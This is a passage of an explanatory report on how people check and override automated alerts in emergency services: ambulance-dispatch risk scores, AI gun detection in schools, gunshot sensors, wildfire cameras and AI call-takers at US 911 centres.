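The same kind of arithmetic suggests that dispatchers were not very good at choosing when to override the score. The score changed their choice in about 27% of situations and raised overall accuracy by 5.8 points, so accuracy rose by about 22 points on average where they changed their choice. If dispatchers had followed the score when they were unsure and overridden it when they had good grounds, the model's advantage should have been much smaller among the remaining overrides, but it was about the same. Both estimates are imprecise, and a larger trial might well find a difference.

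The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the dispatchers. Crews generally measured vital signs on arrival, and the patient the dispatcher passed over waited longer for a crew. If some of these patients deteriorated while waiting, their NEWS would have risen, making the model look more accurate than it was. Most priority 2 patients probably don't change much in that time, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

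### Red and orange

The two colours were supposed to help dispatchers decide when to doubt the model, but they had almost no effect on compliance. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of the red, high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of the orange, low-confidence ones.

The colours carried useful information. The top-scored patient had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of the red situations and 67.4% of the orange ones. Spangler and colleagues also estimated the accuracy of a mixed rule that follows the model when the mark is red and keeps the dispatcher's actual choice when it is orange. The estimate was 71.8%, almost as good as the 72.2% for always following the model.

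That makes it possible to work out roughly where the overrides did their damage:

| | Red (high confidence) | Orange (low confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of situations (rough) | 43% | 57% |
| Dispatcher followed the score | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Model's choice was correct | 78.5% | 67.4% |
| Dispatcher's final choice was correct (rough) | 70% | 67% |

Overrides in the red situations accounted for about 3.5 of the 3.9 points lost. Dispatchers rejected the advice about 50 times in those situations and made about 23 fewer correct choices than the model. In the orange situations they rejected it more than 70 times and made about three fewer correct choices. The numbers are small and the analysis was not planned before the trial, so the exact split could easily be different. But the direction makes sense, since a person has more chance of improving on the model's advice when it is a guess than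 when it is a well-founded estimate.

Dispatchers followed the weak orange recommendations as often as the strong red ones, but this may not have been overreliance. The orange recommendations were still right more often than unaided dispatchers, who were right in 62.5% of all situations and would probably have done worse in the orange ones, which tend to be close calls. Dispatchers more clearly erred by relying too little on the red recommendations.

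Spangler and colleagues conclude from their trial and the Copenhagen one that researchers need to understand how to build trust in such tools. Building trust in general may be the wrong goal, because more trust in the red marks would have helped, but more trust in the orange ones would have changed very little.

The reason dispatchers ignored the colours is unknown. The percentages in the table come from the trial's own results, so dispatchers could not have known them, and an orange mark may not have told them how much less reliable the advice was. Red and orange also both look like warnings, and because red often marks the most urgent patients in emergency work, a dispatcher glancing at the screen could take the colour as a measure of how ill the patient was. A plain statement such as "right about four times in five" might work better. Training might too, though researchers have tested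 it mostly outside dispatch centres.

### The case against routine override

If the estimates are roughly right, a centre that wanted the sickest patients to get help first could tell its dispatchers to stop overriding the score, or let the software assign the ambulance.

A dispatcher can improve on a more accurate model only by having information the model lacks and recognising when it outweighs the information the model has. If both are using much the same notes, most overrides replace a better judgement with a worse one. The dispatcher will sometimes be right, and will remember those occasions, but patients will be worse off on average.

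The argument also gets stronger as models improve. The MADLAD model mostly counts words and pairs of words in the nurses' notes. Current language models can process the meaning of a note, and they have far outperformed physicians in some tests of diagnosis.

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, which are closer to a dispatcher's work, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

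Another study in *Science*, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, used real emergency patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reported that the researchers graded diagnoses at three moments between triage and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

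If physicians score 33 points lower than a machine on emergency cases, it is hard to see why a dispatcher with only a minute to decide should override one.

But the Microsoft study tested an easier task than emergency dispatch in one important respect. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulated cases used in an earlier version of the study. The physician or AI starts with a two- or three-sentence summary and must ask for everything else. A second AI model has the full case file and answers each question in clinical language. If the physician or AI orders a test that wasn't in the original case, the second model makes up a result consistent with the rest of the file.

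Frightened callers misjudge breathing, leave out medication and sometimes can't see the patient. An AI that is excellent at choosing the next question may perform much worse when the caller's answer is wrong, and the simulation did not test this.

The study also compared the system with individual physicians and did not measure patient outcomes in real care. It shows that the AI was better at diagnosis, but not what happens when a physician sees the AI's answer and can reject it. The small Swedish trial is better evidence on that question, despite its flaws, because its dispatchers received advice while real patients were waiting.

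### What the model could not know

The main reply to the case against override is that the trial left out many of the situations in which overriding makes most sense. Dispatchers were supposed to exclude any case where geography, the weather or help already at the scene would decide who went first. The 72.2% figure is therefore an estimate of what full compliance achieves after a person has decided that the score should determine priority. A ban on overrides in daily use would also cover cases the trial was meant to exclude, such as a man lying outdoors in January, and the trial does not support that.

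Such cases may be common. During the trial, 12,650 potentially eligible patients waited more than 30 minutes for dispatch, which usually indicates a shortage of ambulances, but the randomised situations involved only 4,207. Nobody knows how many of the rest were left out for good reasons and how many because dispatchers were busy.

But this reply applies to only some overrides. The 126 overrides in the trial came after the screening, so most were probably disagreements about how ill the patients were. These seem to have turned out worse than following the model's advice would have, even though dispatchers were supposed to consult the nurses first.

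A better defence of these clinical overrides may be that dispatchers were considering something NEWS doesn't measure, such as pain. A dispatcher who sends the first ambulance to a woman with a broken hip, ahead of a feverish man in less distress, has made a reasonable choice that the trial would probably count as an error. The model tended to prioritise patients with fever or infection, breathing difficulty and general complaints of old age. Fever and breathing difficulty tend to raise NEWS, and the researchers had chosen the risk score's weights to make it behave like NEWS.

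The researchers also checked the choices against a composite of the four outcomes that the model predicts. At the Uppsala site, the patient who got the first ambulance had the highest composite score in 69.6% of situations with the risk score and 63.0% without it. This makes it less likely that the benefit was an artifact of using NEWS, but it is not conclusive, because the model had been trained on those same four outcomes.

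Dispatchers' power to override also guards against failures too rare to affect an average over 660 situations. Early in the trial, monitoring suggested that the model might be getting worse, and the researchers retrained it on newer data. If a software update had scrambled the scores for an afternoon, the dispatchers would probably have been the first able to notice.

Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and the authority to override, with a set procedure for disagreements and low-confidence predictions. Their reasons are legal and ethical, so the recommendation doesn't depend on overrides being more accurate. Public acceptance may be another reason. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* (Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a German survey of 497 people that found moderate support for an AI adviser to emergency physicians.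 But the survey described the physician as still making every decision, so it can't show how people would feel about a system that nobody could overrule.

A centre can let dispatchers override the model without treating all overrides alike. Under the mixed rule that Spangler and colleagues tested on their data, dispatchers would still have made the final decision in the orange situations, more than half of the total, and the result would have been only 0.4 points worse than following the model every time. For the red ones, a centre could ask dispatchers to give a specific reason for an override, such as "he's alone on an icy pavement" or "the nurse says she could barely speak".

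No trial has tested such a rule, and busy dispatchers might type anything or stop overriding the score altogether. Lee and colleagues also want centres to record every AI output, override and final decision. If those records included the reasons for each override, a centre could check after a year which reasons had led dispatchers to the sicker patient.

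## Two false gun alerts in schools: a cancellation that was missed and a review that failed

The Swedish dispatchers who overrode a risk score also decided where the ambulance went, so each override took effect at once. With gun detection in schools, one person may judge an alert false while another calls the police about it, as happened at Kenwood High School in Maryland in October 2025. Seven weeks later, at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, reviewers who were supposed to stop false alerts let through one triggered by a clarinet, and police searched the school for a rifle.

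### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Baltimore County's public schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, to search security camera footage for objects that look like guns. When a detection passes a set threshold, Omnilert's own monitoring staff review it before the school district sees it, as Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?*

On the evening of 20 October, a 16-year-old was eating crisps outside the school with friends after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

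| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

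The student told The Banner, a Baltimore news site, that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty crisp packet. Early reports described one handcuffed student, but a lawsuit filed in November 2026 alleges that officers forced four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

Omnilert's reviewers had made the first human mistake by verifying the image as a probable gun. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way the student held it, and said that most people would still see a gun in the picture. Police showed the image to the student, who said it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy. The district's reviewers ruled out a gun within two minutes, so either the image was less convincing than the company suggests or the short video that came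 with it showed that there was no gun.

### Who could call the police

Under the district's rules, its Department of School Safety validates or cancels each alert, and only a validated alert goes to the police as a request for help. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness". Five people from the school system and ten from the police department received the Kenwood alert, according to The Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education.

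The principal received the alert but had no role in deciding how to respond. Even the district was apparently unclear about this. Its spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by going to the school resource officer, then clarified later that week that administrators were expected to work with the central security office. The district told investigators it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove this.

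The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said they also tried to contact safety staff, which was the right thing to do. They noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

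This was overreliance in a narrow sense, because a text contradicting the alert was on the principal's phone. But the principal had looked at the footage and tried to check with someone, and a more sceptical person could have missed the same text.

The alert may also have overstated the chance of a gun. It gave a 90% probability, according to the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the students' lawyers. If that figure were accurate, about nine in ten alerts with the same score would show a gun. Yet the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts Omnilert had forwarded to the district over two years required notifying the police. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since other alerts may have had lower scores. Still, a principal who saw "90%"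 without knowing the district's record would have had good reason to worry.

The inspector general's figure does not establish the false positive rate of more than 99% that the lawsuit claims. As Matthews points out, some of the alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. The figure does show how much the district depended on its reviewers. Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the software's initial detections, so fewer than one in 2,500 of those detections required a police response.

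### What a cancellation has to do

The district sent cancellations to the staff who received alerts, so requiring that everyone who gets an alert also gets the cancellation would not have been enough at Kenwood. The cancellation came as a separate message, and the original alert apparently still looked convincing to anyone who opened it. It would have been safer to change the alert itself, so that the principal's link opened a picture with "cancelled" written across it.

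Even that would not have updated copies of the alert. The complaint alleges that the principal sent the school resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, which would still show a suspected gun whatever happened to the alert later. By the time the first officer arrived, the alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, with no indication that it came from software or that three people had already rejected it.

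One of those three was from the police department, so the department had the correct answer at 7:06. It sent officers anyway because the people handling the precinct's call evidently didn't have that answer. The inspector general also warned in its report that the school system loses control over an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

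The students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, propose in *Omnilert Litigation* that cancellations appear automatically in the dispatch system and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers. They would also require the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

The last of these needs an exception, because reviewers can wrongly cancel a real alert, and a principal who sees a gun through the office window shouldn't have to ask permission to call the police. The rule makes sense for a caller whose only evidence is the cancelled image. Checking an alert's status takes time, but officers can set out while the dispatcher phones the safety office. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, which is long enough for a phone call if somebody at the safety office answers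 in the evening.

Sending alerts to fewer people is simpler. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends possible weapon alerts only to its security team, whose director told The Banner that "principals are not security experts." He said the district had no false positives, but he also described following up alerts about students playing with toy weapons, so he presumably meant that no alert had led to a mistaken police response. But a principal who doesn't receive the alerts may learn of a real gun later, and the principal is often best placed to move students out of the way.

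### A clarinet in Florida

Lawton Chiles Middle School uses a system from another company, ZeroEyes. ZeroEyes software scans camera footage for guns, and its employees check possible detections before alerting anyone. The company hires people with military or police experience for this because they are calm under pressure and "very good at identifying guns", its co-founder said in The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

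On 9 December 2025 these reviewers approved an image of a person in camouflage holding a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle", as the police report put it. The school went into lockdown. An officer arrived within minutes and searched classrooms, but found no gunman and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy with a clarinet. He was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day. Police took no further action.

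Accounts differ on what the dispatchers looked at. The Post reports that they looked more closely at the image ZeroEyes had flagged. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*, which also draws on the police report, refers to a further review of the school's security cameras. If the dispatchers used only the original image, the company's reviewers could have seen the clarinet too. Other footage would have given the dispatchers new evidence, which is usually a better check than a second opinion on the same image.

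The reviewers' mistake was an error of commission, and their working conditions made it likely. They look at images that software has already marked as possible guns, and they know seconds may matter. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that a person in that position "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon." He seems right about borderline images, but Omnilert's filtering suggests that vendors' reviews stop most false detections.

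The reviewers probably also didn't know the most useful fact, that students had come to school in costume. Anyone in the school office could have told them. Experience with real weapons doesn't help much with this, and it may even make a reviewer quicker to see a shooter's stance in a boy playing around with a clarinet.

The first review also failed at Kenwood, where Omnilert's reviewers confirmed a false alert. The district's own staff then checked it again before anyone was supposed to call the police. Neither the Post nor WKMG describes a second check at Lawton Chiles before police set out. But the Florida dispatchers kept checking after they had sent an officer, and they could reach him by radio before he found the boy. At Kenwood, the correction was ready eleven minutes before the principal raised the alarm, but it still didn't reach the officers in time.

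### "Better to dispatch"

ZeroEyes denied making a mistake. "That was better to dispatch than not dispatch," its co-founder told The Washington Post, adding that school and police leaders want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent told a parent that the safety system had worked as intended. Omnilert and Baltimore County's schools said much the same about Kenwood, although Omnilert also expressed regret, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025).

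There is a good argument for sending police even when a real gun is unlikely. Suppose that sending them to a real gun prevents, on average, 100 times as much harm as sending them to a false alarm causes. Then it is worth sending them whenever the chance of a real gun is above about 1%. The ratio is invented, but shootings are terrible enough to make a low threshold reasonable. The ZeroEyes reviewers believed they saw a figure in camouflage and a tactical vest who seemed to be aiming a rifle down a school corridor. That probably meets the threshold, so sending police was defensible, even though the reviewers were wrong about the object.

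The same argument doesn't support sending police on every doubtful alert. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts required the police, so the average alert fell below even that generous threshold. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023. If it received 3,000 over two years, always dispatching police would have meant armed officers going to a school about four times a day.

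The argument also doesn't excuse what happened at Kenwood. The district had a procedure for deciding whether to send police, followed it, and decided not to send them, but its response worked as designed only for the first two minutes. Omnilert can fairly say that its product worked as designed, in that it flagged a possible threat and passed it to people for review.

A false armed response is also more dangerous than a false cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen, which mainly tied up an ambulance and a physician. When armed officers confront a teenager they believe has a gun, someone could be shot. No physical injuries were reported at either school, but the Kenwood student went into therapy and began avoiding the benches where police had detained him. His grandfather said officers had pointed eight guns at the boy.

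Repeated false alarms may also make people respond less carefully to a real one. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, which trains school staff, warned of this "alarm fatigue" after the Florida incident. Nobody seems to have measured it in schools, and it doesn't explain Kenwood very well. If there were 3,000 alerts across 165 schools, each school averaged fewer than one a month. The principal also acted on this alert rather than ignoring it. Unfamiliarity with the procedure is a more likely cause.

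The benefits are harder to weigh because most of the figures come from people with a stake in the systems. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. A Baltimore County councilman said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. These are presumably real successes, but a count of detected weapons doesn't show how many false alerts came with them or how many of the guns someone would have found anyway.

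Tolerating false alerts doesn't guarantee that a system will catch a real gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert. The system missed the gun because the shooter was too far from the cameras. Reviewers who were quicker to raise the alarm would have made no difference, because they only see what the software flags.

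A dispatcher can also send officers while telling them that software flagged the object, that nobody at the school has reported a gun, and that someone is still checking the footage. Neither case provides evidence on whether officers would then approach a student differently. But telling them this takes almost no effort, and it gives them a reason to look at the student's hands before drawing a weapon.

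### Retraining, and two lawsuits

A week after the Kenwood incident, the district and the police department promised more training. The district added reminders about Omnilert to its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns directly to one of two senior officials. The police department said it would remind school resource officers of their after-hours procedures, as The Banner reported.

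In November 2025, the inspector general published the results of the state investigation and recommended training twice a year for the district's executive staff and the police, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone would see an alert in the same format. The investigation found that the software had shown no racial bias, because it detects objects and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if it has more trouble with dark skin in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing false alert rates between groups. The student's grandfather, whose family is Black, was not persuaded, and also wondered whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

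The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained all administrators in November. Its statement to WMAR gave details about training and reminders but did not mention a shorter list of recipients or a change to how cancellations appear. Training can teach a principal whom to phone, but it is less likely to help someone who, months later, believes a student has a gun and needs to notice a text message behind an enlarged picture. The recommendation to use the app addresses the cause more directly, provided the app makes a cancellation impossible to miss.

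A student injured at Antioch sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the company had not adequately disclosed its system's limitations. On 17 November the four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. They want damages and an order stopping the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. They allege that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That is an overstatement, since the district had a protocol and its reviewers followed it. The students have a stronger argument about what happened next, because nothing in the procedure stopped a cancelled alert from reaching the police by another route. The courts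 have not yet decided either case.

Neither the Post nor WKMG reports any change to how ZeroEyes or the Florida district reviews alerts. The principal of Lawton Chiles wrote to families on the day of the lockdown and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. The letter mentioned a musical instrument but left out the camouflage and the tactical vest. One parent, who supported the system, complained to WKMG that people were now joking about the incident.

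## Gunshot sensors and wildfire cameras: checking an alert against other evidence

New York police responded to 940 gunshot alerts in June 2023 and confirmed a shooting at 122 of them. The alerts came from ShotSpotter, a system of street microphones and software. As with the school gun detectors, a company employee reviews each detection before the police hear about it. Several cities have published audits of ShotSpotter, and one audit can be used to estimate how much a second source of evidence adds to an alert.

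### From microphone to patrol car

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how a detected sound leads to a police response. Several sensors pick up a bang, and the system locates its source from the time and angle at which the sound reached each sensor. An algorithm flags sounds that resemble gunfire. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. In Chicago, a police analyst then reported the alert to the city's emergency communications office, which sent officers with the same priority as a gun crime in progress. The officers searched for victims, shell casings and witnesses.

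The company's reviewers work fast. In June 2023, New York police received alerts an average of 43 seconds after the sound, according to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. Reviewers dismiss most of what the sensors pick up, but they use the same recording the algorithm analyzed and know how it classified the sound. According to a confidential company document obtained by the Associated Press, they are supposed to consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree".

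The Associated Press reported that, according to the company in 2021, reviewers overruled the algorithm about 10% of the time. That could mean the algorithm is usually right or that reviewers tend to defer to it. Having some reviewers judge recordings without seeing the algorithm's answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

Dispatchers often add no check of their own. New York sent officers to all 940 alerts. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, officers watch for alerts on an app, and any free officer must respond without waiting for a dispatcher (Gettleman and Kendall, *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, 2025). Pittsburgh allows more checking because staff at its police monitoring centre receive the recording and can look at nearby cameras (City Controller, *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System*, 2025).

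### What auditors could confirm

| City and period | Alerts | Confirmed | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | 9.1% | A report of a crime that probably involved a gun |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | 13% | Physical evidence, video, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call |
| Fayetteville, September 2023 to March 2025 | 975 | 33% | Any evidence, victim, witness, arrest or police report |

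New York's other sampled months ranged from 8% to 20%. In Chicago, one in six alerts had no recorded outcome, and excluding them raises the city's share to 10.9%. The table can't be used to rank the cities because their definitions differ too much: a single witness was enough in Fayetteville, while Chicago required a crime report.

Pittsburgh's controller called 63% of gunshot-sensor alerts "productive", but that figure included alerts that officers closed with no report needed, so it is not the share confirmed as gunfire. Comparing the alerts with 911 calls is more useful. Officers judged 25% of alerts and 24% of calls unfounded, and wrote reports on 16% of alerts and 14% of calls. By that measure, the sensors were about as reliable as the public, who also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

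SoundThinking (2024), the company that makes ShotSpotter, called the New York audit "gravely flawed". It argued that a lack of evidence doesn't show that nobody fired a gun, because shooters take their weapons with them, revolvers don't eject casings, wounded people leave and witnesses refuse to talk. It also cited a police estimate that 75% to 80% of shootings in New York are never reported to 911, and attached recordings of what it considers obvious gunshots that police had not confirmed.

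The company is right about the main point. New York police confirmed 13% of the alerts and had a specific reason, such as firecrackers, to reject only 5%. Nobody knows whether the other 82% were correct, so the share of correct alerts that month could be anywhere from 13% to 95%. That range is almost no help to an officer deciding how much to trust the next alert.

The company's evidence does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the company chose the recordings. Estimates of unreported gunfire can also be circular. The Chicago inspector general cites research from Washington, DC, in which only 12.4% of shootings led to a 911 call. But that research used ShotSpotter data, so any false alert would have counted as an unreported shooting. The New York estimate may have the same problem. A better test would be to mix recordings from a random sample of unconfirmed alerts with recordings of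 known gunshots and fireworks, then play them to independent listeners.

SoundThinking also says that its New York contract requires 90% accuracy. The contract defines accuracy as the number of alerts divided by the total of alerts and shootings that the system missed or wrongly dismissed, so false alerts raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, 105 alerts and 30 missed or wrongly dismissed shootings produced a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised it to 90% without the system detecting any more shootings. The New York City Comptroller later complained that the contract rewards over-reporting, in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*.

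Unconfirmed alerts can also affect people who were nowhere near the reported gunfire. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found police reports in which officers mentioned the overall number of ShotSpotter alerts in an area when explaining why they had stopped someone. If those officers treated each alert as a shooting, they were relying on alerts that police had mostly failed to confirm.

Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago. In November 2026 its voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). The city has since been revising its plan for a trial (CBS News, *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*). Adding a blind listening test to the trial would be cheap.

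### What a second source adds

Suppose an alert is right 18% of the time, like the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen. Of 1,000 alerts, 180 are real and 820 are false. Suppose also that a second source, perhaps a witness, supports the alert in 80% of real events and 8% of false alarms. It will support 144 real alerts and about 66 false ones, so an alert with this support is right about 69% of the time.

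The shortcut is to use odds:

*odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the second source is to support the alert when the event is real than when it is not. Here the ratio is 10, so odds of 18 to 82 become 180 to 82, which is again a probability of about 69%.

Instead of a witness, the second source might be a colleague who has seen the alert and replays the same recording. If this colleague agrees with 98% of the real alerts and 90% of the false ones, their agreement raises the probability that the alert is real from 18% to only 19%. A dispatcher who counts the colleague as an independent source will believe the alert is probably right when it is still probably wrong.

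Two sources are independent here if an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Using separate equipment doesn't guarantee this. A firework can set off the gunshot sensors and also sound like a shot to neighbours, so a caller who heard bangs adds less evidence than one who saw a man with a gun. It is therefore more useful to ask callers what they saw than whether they heard shots.

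A second look at the same data can still help if the first was crude. ShotSpotter's reviewers remove most of the sounds its sensors pick up, and Omnilert's removed 96% of its software's detections. But the alerts that reach a dispatcher are either real or false alarms that got past both the software and a reviewer, so another person checking the same recording has far fewer errors left to find.

### How much a 911 call is worth

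Fayetteville's records allow a rough estimate of a real likelihood ratio. Gettleman and Kendall found that police confirmed 137 of the 204 alerts that came with a 911 call (67%) and 183 of the 771 without one (24%). Since police confirmed 33% of all alerts, a call multiplied the odds of confirmation by about 4, which is useful but well below the 10 in the example.

Even 4 may be too high, because finding a witness counted as confirmation and the witness could be the caller. Shell casings avoid that problem. Police found them after 52.5% of alerts with a call and 16.5% of those without, a ratio of about 3.5. The number of shots still skews this comparison, because a burst of gunfire leaves more casings than a single shot and also prompts more people to call. Calls accompanied 31% of alerts for multiple gunshots and 12% of those for a single shot.

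The absence of a call is much weaker evidence. It multiplied the odds of confirmation by only about 0.6, and 57% of the confirmed alerts in Fayetteville had no call. In New York, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had none. Operators who ignored alerts until somebody phoned would miss many real shootings.

Responding only to alerts accompanied by a call would miss few of the worst shootings. Police in Fayetteville identified victims after 12.3% of alerts with a call and 0.5% of those without, and all the homicides had a call. First responders gave aid to victims after only about three of the 771 alerts without a call. Officers typically spent around 11 minutes at the scene of each one, or roughly 140 hours over 18 months. Cities would differ on whether helping three wounded people justifies that time or officers could put it to better use.

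Gettleman and Kendall suggest that when police are short of officers, they could give lower priority to alerts without a call if the system detected a single shot or labelled the sound only "probable gunfire". When there was no call, officers found casings after 11% of single-shot alerts and 8% of probable-gunfire alerts, compared with 23% of multiple-shot alerts. The suggestion seems reasonable, provided that a later call moves the alert back up the queue.

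### Smoke on a hillside

Wildfire cameras pose a different checking problem, because real smoke isn't always an emergency. The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than a thousand cameras across the state. CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, uses AI to search the footage for smoke. The software alerts staff at the agency's command centres, who look at the footage and decide whether to send crews. Having the same centre check alerts and decide whether to send crews makes it less likely that a rejected alert will still reach responders, as one did at Kenwood High School.

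Staff can compare an alert with other cameras, satellite data, maps of planned burns and 911 calls. The best choice depends on what else the smoke might be:

- **Dust, fog or low cloud.** Satellite heat readings are a good check, because dust isn't hot. A second camera may be fooled in the same way as the first, although a different angle or a few minutes of movement can help.
- **A planned burn.** Satellites, cameras and passing drivers will all agree that there is a fire, and they will all be right. Only a burn map or a call to the crew in charge can explain it, and the map can't show whether the burn has escaped.
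- **A real fire in an uncertain place.** A second camera is the most useful check here. Each camera gives a direction, and the fire is where the two lines cross.

A satellite image that shows no fire is weak evidence against one, much like the absence of a 911 call after a gunshot alert. Cloud may hide the fire, or it may still be too small to register, which is when a crew could put it out most easily.

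An agency could show that its camera system is fast by counting the fires the cameras spotted before anyone phoned. To show how far dispatchers should trust the alerts, it would also have to publish how many its staff rejected and how many fires the software missed.

### Sending help before the checks are finished

Many checks take less time than the drive to the scene. After dispatch, officers took an average of three minutes to arrive in New York and nearly six in Fayetteville. If the dispatcher can reach the officers by radio, checking the alert while they drive does not delay help for the victim.

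Sending responders before checking a second source leaves them less available to everyone else, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the check takes two minutes, and responders turn back if the second source doesn't support the alert. Sending them immediately gets help to 144 real emergencies two minutes sooner, but wastes at least two minutes of driving on each of the 790 alerts that the second source doesn't support. So sending first is worthwhile if a minute saved in a real emergency matters more than about five and a half minutes of wasted driving, or eleven if the return trip counts.

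Sending a vehicle before checking the alert is an easy choice when someone could be bleeding from a gunshot wound, or when a grass fire could be spreading on a hot, windy day. The choice is harder when the vehicle is the last one free in the district. A dispatcher might then reasonably wait for a quick check, especially if alerts of that kind have often been wrong.

In the example, 36 of the 790 alerts without supporting evidence were real, so cancelling the response to all of them would abandon a fifth of all the real emergencies. A dispatcher should be reluctant to cancel just because a check finds nothing, though that might justify sending one car instead of three. Finding a harmless cause is a much better reason to cancel, for example when a camera shows children with firecrackers or the burn crew confirms by phone that the smoke is theirs.

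A sensible order for a dispatcher would be:

1. Look for anything already on the system from another source, such as a 911 call nearby or a planned burn. This takes seconds.
2. Send help if delay could be serious, and tell the responders what nobody has confirmed yet.
3. Ask a caller, or someone at the location, what they can see.
4. Look at a camera in a different place.
5. Go back to the original recording or image last. It may reveal details, such as the number of shots, but it is unlikely to settle whether the alert is real.

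This order follows from the arithmetic, and a trial might show that dispatchers can't manage it during a busy shift. The benefit of a faster response is also uncertain. Fayetteville's officers reached the scene about two minutes sooner after an alert than after a 911 call alone, and New York's were 98 seconds faster, but Gettleman and Kendall could not tell whether the extra speed helped victims or investigations. Fayetteville's police recorded what they found after each ShotSpotter alert, but the evaluators had no comparable data for 911 calls, so they couldn't tell whether alerts or calls were right more often.

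## US 911 centres: AI that answers, transcribes and summarises calls

An AI phone agent can finish a call before anyone at the emergency centre knows about it, whereas someone sees a gunshot sensor's false alarm and can question it. US centres mostly use these agents on non-emergency lines, but New Orleans also uses AI to screen a few 911 calls. In Sumter County, Florida, people still answer every 911 call, and software transcribes and summarises it.

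### Lake County: a voice agent for routine calls

At Lake County 911 in Indiana, an AI call-taker named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). The centre was critically short of staff. It serves 17 communities and 42 public safety agencies, according to Lake County Emergency Communications.

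AVA is also the name of a voice agent that Aurelian, a Seattle company, supplies to centres in several states. Callers explain their problem in their own words, and AVA asks questions, gives information or takes a report. Other centres have explained what makes AVA pass a call to a person, though Lake County's settings may differ.

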